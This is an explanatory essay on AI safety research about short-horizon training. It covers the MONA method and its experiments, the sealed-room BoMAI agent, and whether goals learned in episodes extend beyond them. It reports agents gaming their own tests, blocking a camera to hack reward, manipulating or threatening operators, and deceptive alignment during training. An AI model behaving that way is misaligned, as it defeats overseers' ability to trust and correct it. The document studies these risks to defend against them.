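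They define the method by changing what training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the expected return over the rest of the episode. Myopic optimisation sets γ to 0, so that only the reward for the current step counts. MONA adds the overseer's forecast to that reward, so at step i training maximises

I(i) + A(i)

where I(i) is the immediate reward from the task and A(i) is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice one rating may cover both. The change to the training program is small. It lets the agent act through a whole episode as usual, cuts the record into episodes of one step each, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then applies a standard learning algorithm.

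The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings of single replies already comes close to this approach, because raters often consider a reply's likely effects and the chatbot gets no reward for how the conversation goes afterwards. But rating every step does not make training myopic if later rewards can still reinforce earlier actions. In that case, the agent learns to make each step look good while also preparing a reward hack.

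Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the objective counts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on. Every state leads to a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, the only rewards that count at step i are I(i) and A(i), so the agent has an incentive to control only the next state and those two rewards.

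An agent trained with MONA still gains if its action makes the overseer think better of that action than she should, which Ngo had worried about. The theorem allows this incentive because A(i) is on the list of things worth controlling. However, the agent gains nothing at step 3 from preparing a deception that will take effect at step 7. The proof also assumes the diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval, so it covers only overseers who rate an action without seeing its results.

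Two further results concern how well the agent can perform. If the approval for each action equals the return the best possible policy would get afterwards, an agent that optimises MONA's objective perfectly is itself optimal. If it equals the return some expert would get afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert stamp collector always goes to the shop, which brings 2 stamps today and leads to 10 more over the week. Writing a letter would bring nothing today, but an expert who took over afterwards would collect 25. A perfect imitator goes to the shop and gets 12 stamps, while the MONA agent writes the letter and gets 25. The agent can surpass the expert because it is often easier to judge a situation than to work out how to reach it. Both results assume that the forecasts are correct.

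### What happened in the experiments

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, worked on programming problems in two steps. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, each consisting of an input and the expected output. A second copy of Gemini, which stayed fixed during training, rated the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This reward counted ten times as much as the rating of the tests.

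Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for the program reinforce the writing of the tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained that way was cheating heavily. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, so their ratings stayed high, and the program passed them all. The MONA agent wrote a program that did sort the list. Later in training, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning settled on programs that always return the same value.

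Over ten runs of each method, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests not used in training. Both agents tried cheating during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

The MONA agent could get full marks for either ten varied tests or ten copies of an easy one, so its more varied tests must come partly from habits that Gemini had before the experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it was too good at such problems to leave much room for training. They think the instruction affected learning in subtle ways. The coding result is evidence that MONA did not push the agent towards a cheat that ordinary reinforcement learning reliably taught it, but it is weaker evidence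 about how good a forecast MONA needs.

In another two-step task, on simulated loan applications, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made decisions that depended on an applicant characteristic it was supposed to ignore, while the MONA agent's decisions did not.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, lets researchers vary the horizon over many more steps. It is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The board has 16 squares, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second point always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps, because an episode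 lasts at most 50 steps and the agent can therefore lose at most 0.5 points.

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best honest way of doing the task and used the return it would get from each position as the approval. They trained agents with planning horizons from 1 step up to the whole episode. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which agents went on to block the camera.

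The method tolerated errors in the forecasts if the horizon was suitable. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task more often. But even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon did well without touching the camera. With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. This fits the method's design, which relies on the short horizon for safety and the approval for competence.

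The safe range of horizons depends on how hard the hack is. In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of real systems won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to assume a low number.

These agents learned by exact calculation over every position on the board. The team repeated the comparison with a small neural network trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the team's released data. Ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's figures confirm what the released data contain, but they don't come from independently repeating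 the training.

To test whether MONA worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, the team started the neural network from a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The team plotted the best of three runs and reports that all three looked alike.

In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to find an available long-term strategy. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than its rival in half of them. They could have taken turns winning for a penny. Agents trained across the whole series sometimes tried signalling to each other, but they ended up bidding as high as they could afford, just as agents trained on one auction at a time did. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which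 was more complicated than in the other environments. Training over a long horizon makes a long-term strategy worth learning, but an agent may still fail to learn it.

### Foresight against hindsight

Letting an overseer see what happens next is an obvious way to improve her forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tried an automatic version of this in the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model (one that training did not change) took the second step, and the quality of its decision became the approval for the first. Training still covered only one step at a time, and the agent could no longer cooperate with its later self because the frozen model made the later decision.

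Reward hacking still returned. The agent quickly learned to prepare its first step so that the frozen model would make the decision that scored well, and the forbidden characteristic again affected the results. Because the approval now depended on what happened after the action, the agent had a reason to influence those later events. In the diagram behind the theorem, this dependence adds an arrow from the later outcome to the approval.

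The paper therefore ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself from here | The agent learns only plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | She can misjudge the action itself |
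| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the score | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Most hacks pay again, except those that rely on something the simulator leaves out |
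| She lets the agent finish in reality and adds up the rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects the second method to be right in many cases. It gives the agent more freedom than the first, since people can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised.

Ngo had predicted something close to the loan result. In his example of the novel, the overseer's forecast becomes dangerous when it is detailed enough to contain the text that manipulates her, and he mentioned running a second copy of a simulation as one way to get that much detail. The loan experiment supports his prediction for approval computed from a simulated outcome. He also made the stronger claim that any forecast good enough to train a capable agent has the same weakness. The coding and gridworld results are evidence against that in simple cases, because the agents became competent even though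 the overseer's judgements ignored a good deal or were very noisy. But people know how to do both tasks, and the gridworld approval was calculated from a complete solution, so these results don't test an overseer who has to judge a plan for something she could not build, such as a rocket.

Hindsight also has the advantage of discouraging flattery. When people rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they read it, flattery and false reassurance can get top ratings. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice first. A rater who sees that a cheerful recommendation led to a bad purchase in the simulation has less reason to reward the cheerfulness. MONA, like any method with a short horizon, does nothing to prevent flattery.

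Each approach thus removes an incentive that the other leaves in place. An action can earn more than it deserves under foresight by looking good, while under hindsight an early action can earn more by setting up a later result that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues think that for future systems with superhuman abilities it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means. The main candidate is scalable oversight, their term for methods that help people judge work they could not assess unaided. They are betting that single-step hacks will be easier to prevent than multi-step ones. That bet looks sound for agents that can plan over many steps in ways nobody can follow. It is less convincing for a chatbot giving advice, where a single reply may do the damage and the user can check the outcome.

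The two are not always easy to separate. In Christiano's 2014 essay, Hugh could already enter ratings for past actions. Ngo used the word "semi-myopia" for training in which the overseer watches a whole run and then rates each action in it separately. Such training looks myopic at the level of the learning algorithm, which receives one action and one score at a time. But if a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final result is excellent, she will rate them all highly, much as ordinary reinforcement learning would reward them all.

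### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding task, an agent at the second step could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, without any long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable damage within one step. For a strongly superhuman agent, steps might have to be very small, and nobody knows how small. Demski raised the same difficulty about the agent that cares only about the next second.

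Designers may also want a horizon between one step and the whole episode. The paper describes a version that counts the rewards of the next few steps in full and relies on approval for everything after them. A longer horizon generally makes an agent more capable and more prone to hacking, but not always. In the paper's three-step decision problem, an agent looking one step ahead gets the best possible return of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a long hack without planning it, if the first part happens to bring high reward on its own. The team thinks this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, since few long-term hacks are likely to begin with steps that are worth taking for their immediate reward.

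One-step training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will value only the return on a single action. MONA removes the incentive reinforcement learning gives an agent to hack over several steps, but the agent could still do so for other reasons. For example, other parts of its training may have given it a stable character with aims that extend beyond the step. Of the four pressures towards long-term goals, MONA acts directly on selection by training and leaves the others largely unchanged.

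Agents trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to the best players, who recognised after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to get with MONA. In Go, missing such moves would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward is only a rough guide to what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may be exploiting a mistake in the reward. An overseer who doesn't understand the strategy can't tell which, so MONA gives up both kinds. A later section discusses how much useful work short-sighted systems can still do.

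People also cannot rate every step of a long training run, so developers would train a model to do it. Heath made a first attempt at this in Camera Dropbox. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent would end up behaving as intended and the other whether it would hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. None of the agents trained on it went back to hacking at a high rate. The best of them never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

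This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance of learning to block a camera first. Most settings were run only once, and the longest run had about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. Heath says that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one. A learned overseer also adds a risk, because it is another imperfect measure that an agent can learn to exploit, even within one step.

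Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought the harm from reward hacking was still limited and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward, so they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. Adding a weak monitor to the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can make matters worse by teaching the agent to avoid detection, which they compared to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic and so selecting for resistant bacteria.

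They expect the balance to shift towards MONA when agents become capable enough that important hacks go undetected, or when agents can prevent people from correcting them. They think MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient. A developer who adopts it will see lower measured reward from the start, and if it works, it will prevent failures that nobody would have detected.

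## A boxed agent whose concern ends with the episode

MONA stops an agent from gaining reward through multi-step plans. Another approach lets the agent plan as well as it can within an episode, but uses a sealed room so that it gains nothing by affecting the world outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI is meant for proving results about a very capable agent. Nobody could run it as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

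### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise the total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

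Suppose BoMAI persuaded the operator to go out and seize control of whatever determines its rewards. The episode would be over and its rewards settled by the time he walked through the door, so BoMAI would gain nothing. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has no use for power in the outside world. They contrast BoMAI with AIXI, Hutter's earlier idealised agent, which they expect would take over the world to control its own reward if it found a way.

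If an agent is limited only by a short horizon, a faster agent can fit more into the fixed number of steps. BoMAI's room instead ties the end of the episode to an event that must happen before BoMAI can influence anything outside, so thinking faster doesn't help. Operators can also allow long episodes without giving BoMAI a reason to seek power outside. Designers no longer have to decide how short an episode must be, but they do have to make sure that BoMAI can't influence anything outside the room before the episode ends.

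Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If air gets into either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The hardest channel to close is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box.

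### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI starts with an infinite list of world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from BoMAI's actions and everything that has happened so far. Each has a starting weight, or prior. After every observation, BoMAI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the models that predicted it well. At the start of an episode, it takes the most probable model and follows the plan that the model predicts will earn the most reward in that episode.

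A learner also has to try things out, which is dangerous for an agent this curious. In a forum discussion of the design, Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, remarked that an agent choosing its own experiments would have to try killing everyone in case that turned out to be a cheat code. BoMAI instead hands over whole episodes to a human mentor, a second person who chooses the actions. It does this with probability

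min(1, η × expected information gain)

where the information gain is how much a mentored episode would change its beliefs about the world and the mentor, and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected total. BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, and mentored episodes use it up, so the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero.

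Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin, however small. The proof assumes that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. BoMAI's predictions then become accurate for both its own plans and the mentor's, and since it picks the plan its model rates highest, it can't go on doing worse than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, because it would learn everything it could from its observations, but they don't prove this.

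### Models that misplace the reward

When the door opens, the operator has already given every reward for the episode, but those rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. BoMAI might therefore consider two models, one in which its reward is the number the operator typed and another in which it is the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data equally well. Under the second, though, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that would later overwrite the stored number.

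An agent with the second model still values only the current episode's reward, but it is mistaken about where that reward comes from, which gives it a reason to care what happens after the episode. Value myopia therefore protects people only if the agent is right about the source of its reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent in it will behave well. MONA's theorem rests on a similar diagram and also doesn't establish what a trained agent will believe.

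Because the data can't distinguish the two models, the agent has to rely on its prior. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can use only a working tape with ℓ cells, but between episodes it also has an unlimited tape. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, once for every cell of the limited tape. If β is 0.5 and two models are otherwise alike, the one with 100 extra cells starts with about 10^30 times less weight.

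This penalty favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. If the reward is what the operator typed, a model only has to track the room during the episode. It can compute what happened elsewhere afterwards, when memory use is not penalised. If the reward depends on what BoMAI's actions cause outside, the model has to compute those events before it can output the reward, while memory use is still penalised. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this second, dangerous kind needs more memory during the episode than the true model does. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption.

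Given that assumption, they prove that the probability of BoMAI settling permanently on models that give it no stake in the outside world approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Suppose the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all models that need more memory. Those models may fit the data better for a while by luck, but the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to them for ever is below 1 in 1,000. Designers can improve these odds by lowering β, but they can't calculate how low is enough because they don't know how much memory the true model needs. The harsher penalty on memory also favours crude models over the true one, which BoMAI would probably need more data and mentoring to find.

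A Turing machine can also hold information in its internal states, and the 2019 paper did not specify a penalty for that. The later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), adds one, treating each doubling of the number of states as one more cell of memory.

### How well supported is the assumption about memory?

To test the assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing the task. Networks for the smallest environments, with two to four variables, were 8 to 24 units wide, while those for the largest, with 24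 variables, were 400 and 1,600 units wide.

Cohen and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence and a sign that the assumption can be tested. The evidence is very indirect. The two largest environments have the same number of variables, but the network for one is four times as wide as the network for the other, so width must reflect more than the environment's size. An agent can also choose good actions without modelling its whole environment. Cohen and colleagues say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of that kind.

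The argument about freezing the outside world also supports only part of the formal assumption. The assumption covers every accurate model that fails the paper's definition of "benign", including models whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the world, and the argument gives no reason to expect those models to need extra memory.

In response to Cohen's first draft, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to AI safety forums, suggested that a short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants realise that someone is using their output as predictions. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then change their output to influence our world. The draft used a different prior, which penalised slow computation. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate that prior at some finite stage, and conceded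 that this was very high for practical purposes.

### What happens before the limit

Both theorems describe what happens eventually, after an unspecified number of episodes. Paul Christiano pointed out that, under the draft's prior, a program could escape the penalty for slowness by computing its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table. He estimated that the penalty would start to work only once N exceeded the busy-beaver number for 10^12, which is too large for any computer to calculate. The draft's theorem could therefore be true without guaranteeing anything about any period that matters. Cohen changed the prior in response.

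Christiano also argued that a guarantee about BoMAI's behavior in the limit didn't need the penalty. Whenever BoMAI acts on a false model and the result contradicts it, that model loses weight, so BoMAI can make only a finite number of such mistakes, though one of them could be a takeover. Cohen replied that the penalty was meant to rule out dangerous models before BoMAI acted on them. That is a better reason to trust the design than learning from disasters, but the theorem doesn't show which of the two would happen.

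Cohen considered letting the mentor run all the early episodes until the penalty had taken effect. But BoMAI's predictions about its own plans become reliable only after it starts carrying them out, so a risky interval remains however long the mentor is in control. Cohen thought that during that interval BoMAI would be dangerous only if it were confused, much like a self-driving car.

Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason to expect BoMAI to be safe from the start. It should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and mentored episodes could easily teach it this. They expect it to learn this well before it could form a detailed plan for the outside world, which it never observes directly and can only make inferences about. They admit that this argument is "hand-waving".

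If they are right, BoMAI's indifference to the outside world should become more secure as its model of the room improves, whereas a discount restrains an agent less as the agent finds faster routes to its rewards. But as BoMAI becomes more capable, it also gets better at finding leaks in the room and manipulating the operator.

### The operator as the weak point

BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator, who gives the rewards and is within its reach for the whole episode. Dai objected to the draft's use of "benign" for an agent that would hack someone's mind if it could, and suggested "unambitious", which Cohen adopted. Dai thought there was an over 90% chance that something like hypnosis would be the best way to earn reward if episodes and answers were long enough. He worried that the operator might leave with a persuasive but harmful set of ideas and spread them.

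Cohen replied that BoMAI has no reason to spread its ideas, and that extreme effects are unlikely when nothing is optimising for them. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can stop the episode, and adjusting the set-up until manipulation fails. Dai answered that each adjustment would block one form of manipulation and leave BoMAI to find another, so repeated attempts would make a catastrophic form more likely. They did not settle the point. Cohen is right about BoMAI's motives, but persuasion strong enough to win over a wary operator could have serious side effects without anyone intending them.

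Another commenter argued that BoMAI was safe because its operator was easy to fool, so the agent would never need to do anything harder. If designers made the operator hard to fool, a capable agent might look for another way out, such as using its own circuits to affect matter outside the room. Cohen agreed that the design would be unsafe if the room did not fully isolate the agent, but held that its safety came from the room rather than from the ease of fooling the operator.

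BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gave it the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This is a good defence against a threat he recognises. However, people would build BoMAI so that they could act on its advice, and an operator who always does nothing afterwards gets no use out of it.

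### How much a sealed agent can do

BoMAI can earn reward only for work that someone can judge before the door opens. If an operator asks for a cancer treatment, it has an incentive to give a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because a yes would send him out of the room and end its rewards. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room.

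Cohen proposed sending in a cancer researcher to ask BoMAI for a research proposal, which she would test outside. If it failed, she would return better able to judge the next one. Operators could also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own earlier answer. These methods might produce valuable work, but people would have to manage any project that lasted longer than an episode, and BoMAI would receive no reward for the project's outcome. For some tasks a machine could replace the operator, for example by making a protein that BoMAI had designed and measuring its behaviour, but the laboratory would then have to be sealed in with BoMAI.

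The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This is a boxed version of debate, which relies on false arguments being harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent. Dai doubted that this would protect an operator with a weakness that one agent could exploit before the other could expose it.

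In the other variant, the operator ends each episode by reading about a possible event and entering the probability that it will happen. BoMAI's objective is to make that forecast as accurate as possible. It predicts events as if its actions can't affect them, so it has no incentive to make a forecast come true. This is a limited form of consequence-blindness. Cohen had noticed that in an earlier version of this idea, BoMAI might respond to questions about possible drugs by telling the operator to predict that none of them will work, since most don't. He expected a better scoring rule to help.

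Christiano thought that anyone relying on such a system would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. He also questioned its efficiency, because the number of action sequences BoMAI's planning method checks grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Cohen answered that a practical version could use a faster search, but that researchers would have to check whether each approximation undermined the safety argument. If a neural network replaced the explicit list of world-models, the theorems would no longer show even that its goals stopped at the end of the episode.

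## Whether goals learned in episodes stay within them

BoMAI's objective covers only the current episode because its designers wrote that limit into it. Developers who train a neural network choose what to reward rather than writing its goal directly. The goal that training produces may extend further into the future than the rewards did.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes two senses of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* extends from an action to the latest consequences that training actively penalises a model for ignoring.

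What developers call an episode often matches the episode that training incentivises, but they can't assume that it does. The stamp collector's trainers may call a day an episode, but if their algorithm adds up rewards over a week, the incentivised episode is a week. Scoring each day separately usually keeps the incentivised episode to a day. After a good day, the common policy-gradient algorithms reinforce what the collector did that day, but not the writing of the earlier letter that made the day good. But Carlsmith also describes an experiment with another algorithm that ignores reward from later episodes, in which agents sometimes still learned to give up reward in the current episode to get more in later ones. He advises developers to examine each training process closely and to run experiments on it.

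Whatever the training method, the incentivised episode has an upper limit, because each adjustment to a model depends on rewards that have already arrived. If training runs from January to the end of June, the limit is six months, since no adjustment can depend on what happens in August. If a model that wants to collect stamps indefinitely gives some up during training to have more next year, training penalises the loss but cannot reward the later gain.

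So training cannot directly reward concern for anything that happens after the episode, but it can still produce such concern. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it gets in ten minutes, and it learns the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. A model with that goal may get just as much reward in training. Even if it gets slightly less, the goal may survive, because training doesn't remove every imperfection. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. It has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects.

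Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. A longer-term goal might earn more reward within the episode, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for getting coins. Trainers might also reward actions immediately for their expected long-term results, as in non-myopic approval. If their forecasts were perfect, they would adjust the model in the same way as if they had waited for the results. Carlsmith still counts a goal learned this way as reaching beyond the episode, because the later results don't cause the adjustments. One reader thought the concept was confused, and suggested that "this can't happen, by definition" might have to be weakened to "I expect this to be rare".

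### Goals that never had a time limit

The simplest argument for expecting longer-term goals is that a time limit is an extra detail. "Get stamps" takes less to specify than "get stamps before six o'clock today", and if the two earn equal reward, a training process that favours simple solutions will tend to produce the first. Carlsmith adds that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain time takes work that developers may not know how to do. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may learn the goal of solving it, with no obvious reason for that goal to disappear when the time is up.

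However, a goal can end with the episode without mentioning time. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to. This goal is about as simple as "stamps". The simplicity argument is therefore stronger for agents that learn to bring about results in the world than for systems that learn to give answers with certain qualities. It also gives little reason to expect one time limit over another, since a month isn't clearly more complicated than five minutes.

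Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's reward. The model with five minutes might calculate that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it writes a letter asking the world to solve it within the next century. If it wrote the letter, it would get no reward for the problem, and training would weaken whatever had led it to do so. But this only works if the model has opportunities during training to give up reward for a long-term goal.

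Even a goal with a limit may reach further than developers intend, because the limit may not be in calendar time. During training, the natural unit might be simulator steps, words produced or clicks. An assistant might learn to finish each task within 100 clicks, but in an office, 100 clicks could take five minutes or a month. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, since a goal stays within the episode only if it stops at a particular point in calendar time.

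It also matters whether a model learns its goal before it gains *situational awareness*, which is the knowledge that it is a model in training and of how that training works. Before the collector has this knowledge, it may not know that there are other days, so wanting stamps and wanting only today's stamps would lead it to act the same way. If it has learned to want stamps in general, it will start to want tomorrow's when it finds out about tomorrow. It may then see that it can collect many more if it gets through training with its goal intact.

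Trainers can look for such a goal before the model knows about training, when it has no reason to hide what it wants. They could offer the collector 20 stamps tomorrow in exchange for 2 today, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith sees this as a real reason for optimism, although it depends on how thorough the trainers are. Once the collector understands training, it might turn down the offer to protect its longer-term goal, so the trainers would learn very little from a refusal. They would therefore need to know when situational awareness begins. A long-term goal can also form after that point. Carlsmith imagines a scientific AI that already understands its training and whose curiosity gradually becomes a wish to understand as much of the universe as it can.

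### Whether training could lengthen a wrong goal

In these cases the long-term goal arises by accident, and training fails to correct it. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) describes how training might instead extend a goal's time horizon because doing so raises reward.

Hubinger assumes that a model first learns rough substitutes for what its trainers want, such as blue stamps when they want all stamps, while also learning how the world works. Refining the substitute brings diminishing gains. He thinks most of the early improvement on hard tasks comes from understanding the world. The model will therefore probably know what its trainers want before its own goal matches theirs, and it will score worse than its knowledge would allow.

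He illustrates three ways of closing this gap with three people who all follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the Bible because he wants to do what it says, and Blaise Pascal obeys because he fears hell. Similarly, training could correct the collector's taste in stamps until it matches the trainers' wishes exactly, or make the collector want whatever the trainers want. Or it could leave the taste for blue stamps alone and extend it into the future, which would give the collector a reason for deceptive alignment.

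Hubinger thinks that each of the first two would take a long series of corrections. Even a model that aims to "do what the trainers want" has to identify the right people and the right sense of "want", and it could get these wrong, as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a human. He thinks extending an existing goal is a smaller change, which is a large part of why he expects deceptive alignment by default. The argument applies to complex objectives. A model that only has to predict text might learn its objective exactly before it understands training, and Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that such models would not be deceptive.

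The main objection is that gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward from where the model is now. David Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a slightly longer goal would not make deception worthwhile. Suppose training has 100 days left and changes preferences slowly. A collector that openly buys only blue stamps gets 10 a day until training ends, then 4 a day because it has lost its preference. A collector that hides this preference by buying every colour gets 4 blue stamps a day during training, then 50 a day because it has kept its preference.

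Over the first H days, where H is more than 100, the first collector gets 1,000 + 4(H − 100) blue stamps and the second gets 400 + 50(H − 100). Hiding the preference therefore gets more blue stamps only if the collector cares about at least the next 114 days. Extending its concern from one day to two, or even to 113, gives it no reason to behave better, so gradient descent has no improvement to follow. A shorter horizon would be enough if the collector thought that training might end sooner. But Wheaton points out that training is long and that oversight is likely to stay strong for much of it. He also expects a slightly longer-term goal to lower the training reward.

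Carlsmith shares the doubt. He asks whether any tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devoted to the far future. Arguments for deceptive alignment often treat a model's goal as separate from its means of achieving goals, so that changing the goal redirects the means. He doubts that people work like this, and if models don't either, training would have to change more than the goal. Still, he doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable. Such intuitions misled people into thinking that eyes couldn't have evolved. A long-term drive might also appear by chance among many others and lead to some strategic good behaviour, which training would then strengthen without having to create the drive.

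Redwood Research raises a further objection. A deceptive model has to keep checking whether pleasing its trainers still serves its later goal. During training it always does, so the checking never affects the model's behavior and may gradually disappear, leaving a model whose goal is simply to do well in training.

Deceptive alignment requires more than a long-term goal. The model must also conclude that pursuing reward now will serve that goal, which Carlsmith lists as a separate condition. A model can reach this conclusion without wanting power. For example, a model that wants its developers to get a pay rise might work for high reward because it expects this to help them get one.

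Hubinger's route requires more than the accidental ones, in which a goal without a time limit persists if training fails to correct it. For training to lengthen a goal's time horizon, each small step along the way must raise the reward.

### Action, episode and deployment

Redwood Research describes *fitness-seekers*, AIs that pursue whatever training selects for. They differ in how far their goals extend. One kind wants the return on its current action, another wants the reward for the whole episode, and a third wants influence over what the AI does in deployment.

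The first two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end, as is usual in training language models. Without discounting, the return on each of the stamp collector's actions is then the day's stamp count. An agent that cares only about the return on its ten o'clock purchase will therefore buy the same stamps as one that cares about the whole day, and training won't favour either. Discounting several rewards at a constant rate doesn't create conflict between the actions either, because the later actions that are best for one step's return are also best for the returns of the steps that follow.

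When training judges actions within the same episode by different standards, an agent with action-level goals, which serves each action's own standard, does better than one that serves the whole episode. MONA judges actions this way deliberately, so it could produce action-level goals. Training can also do this by accident, because some common algorithms limit how much one update can strengthen an action, so the incentives for different actions may not quite agree.

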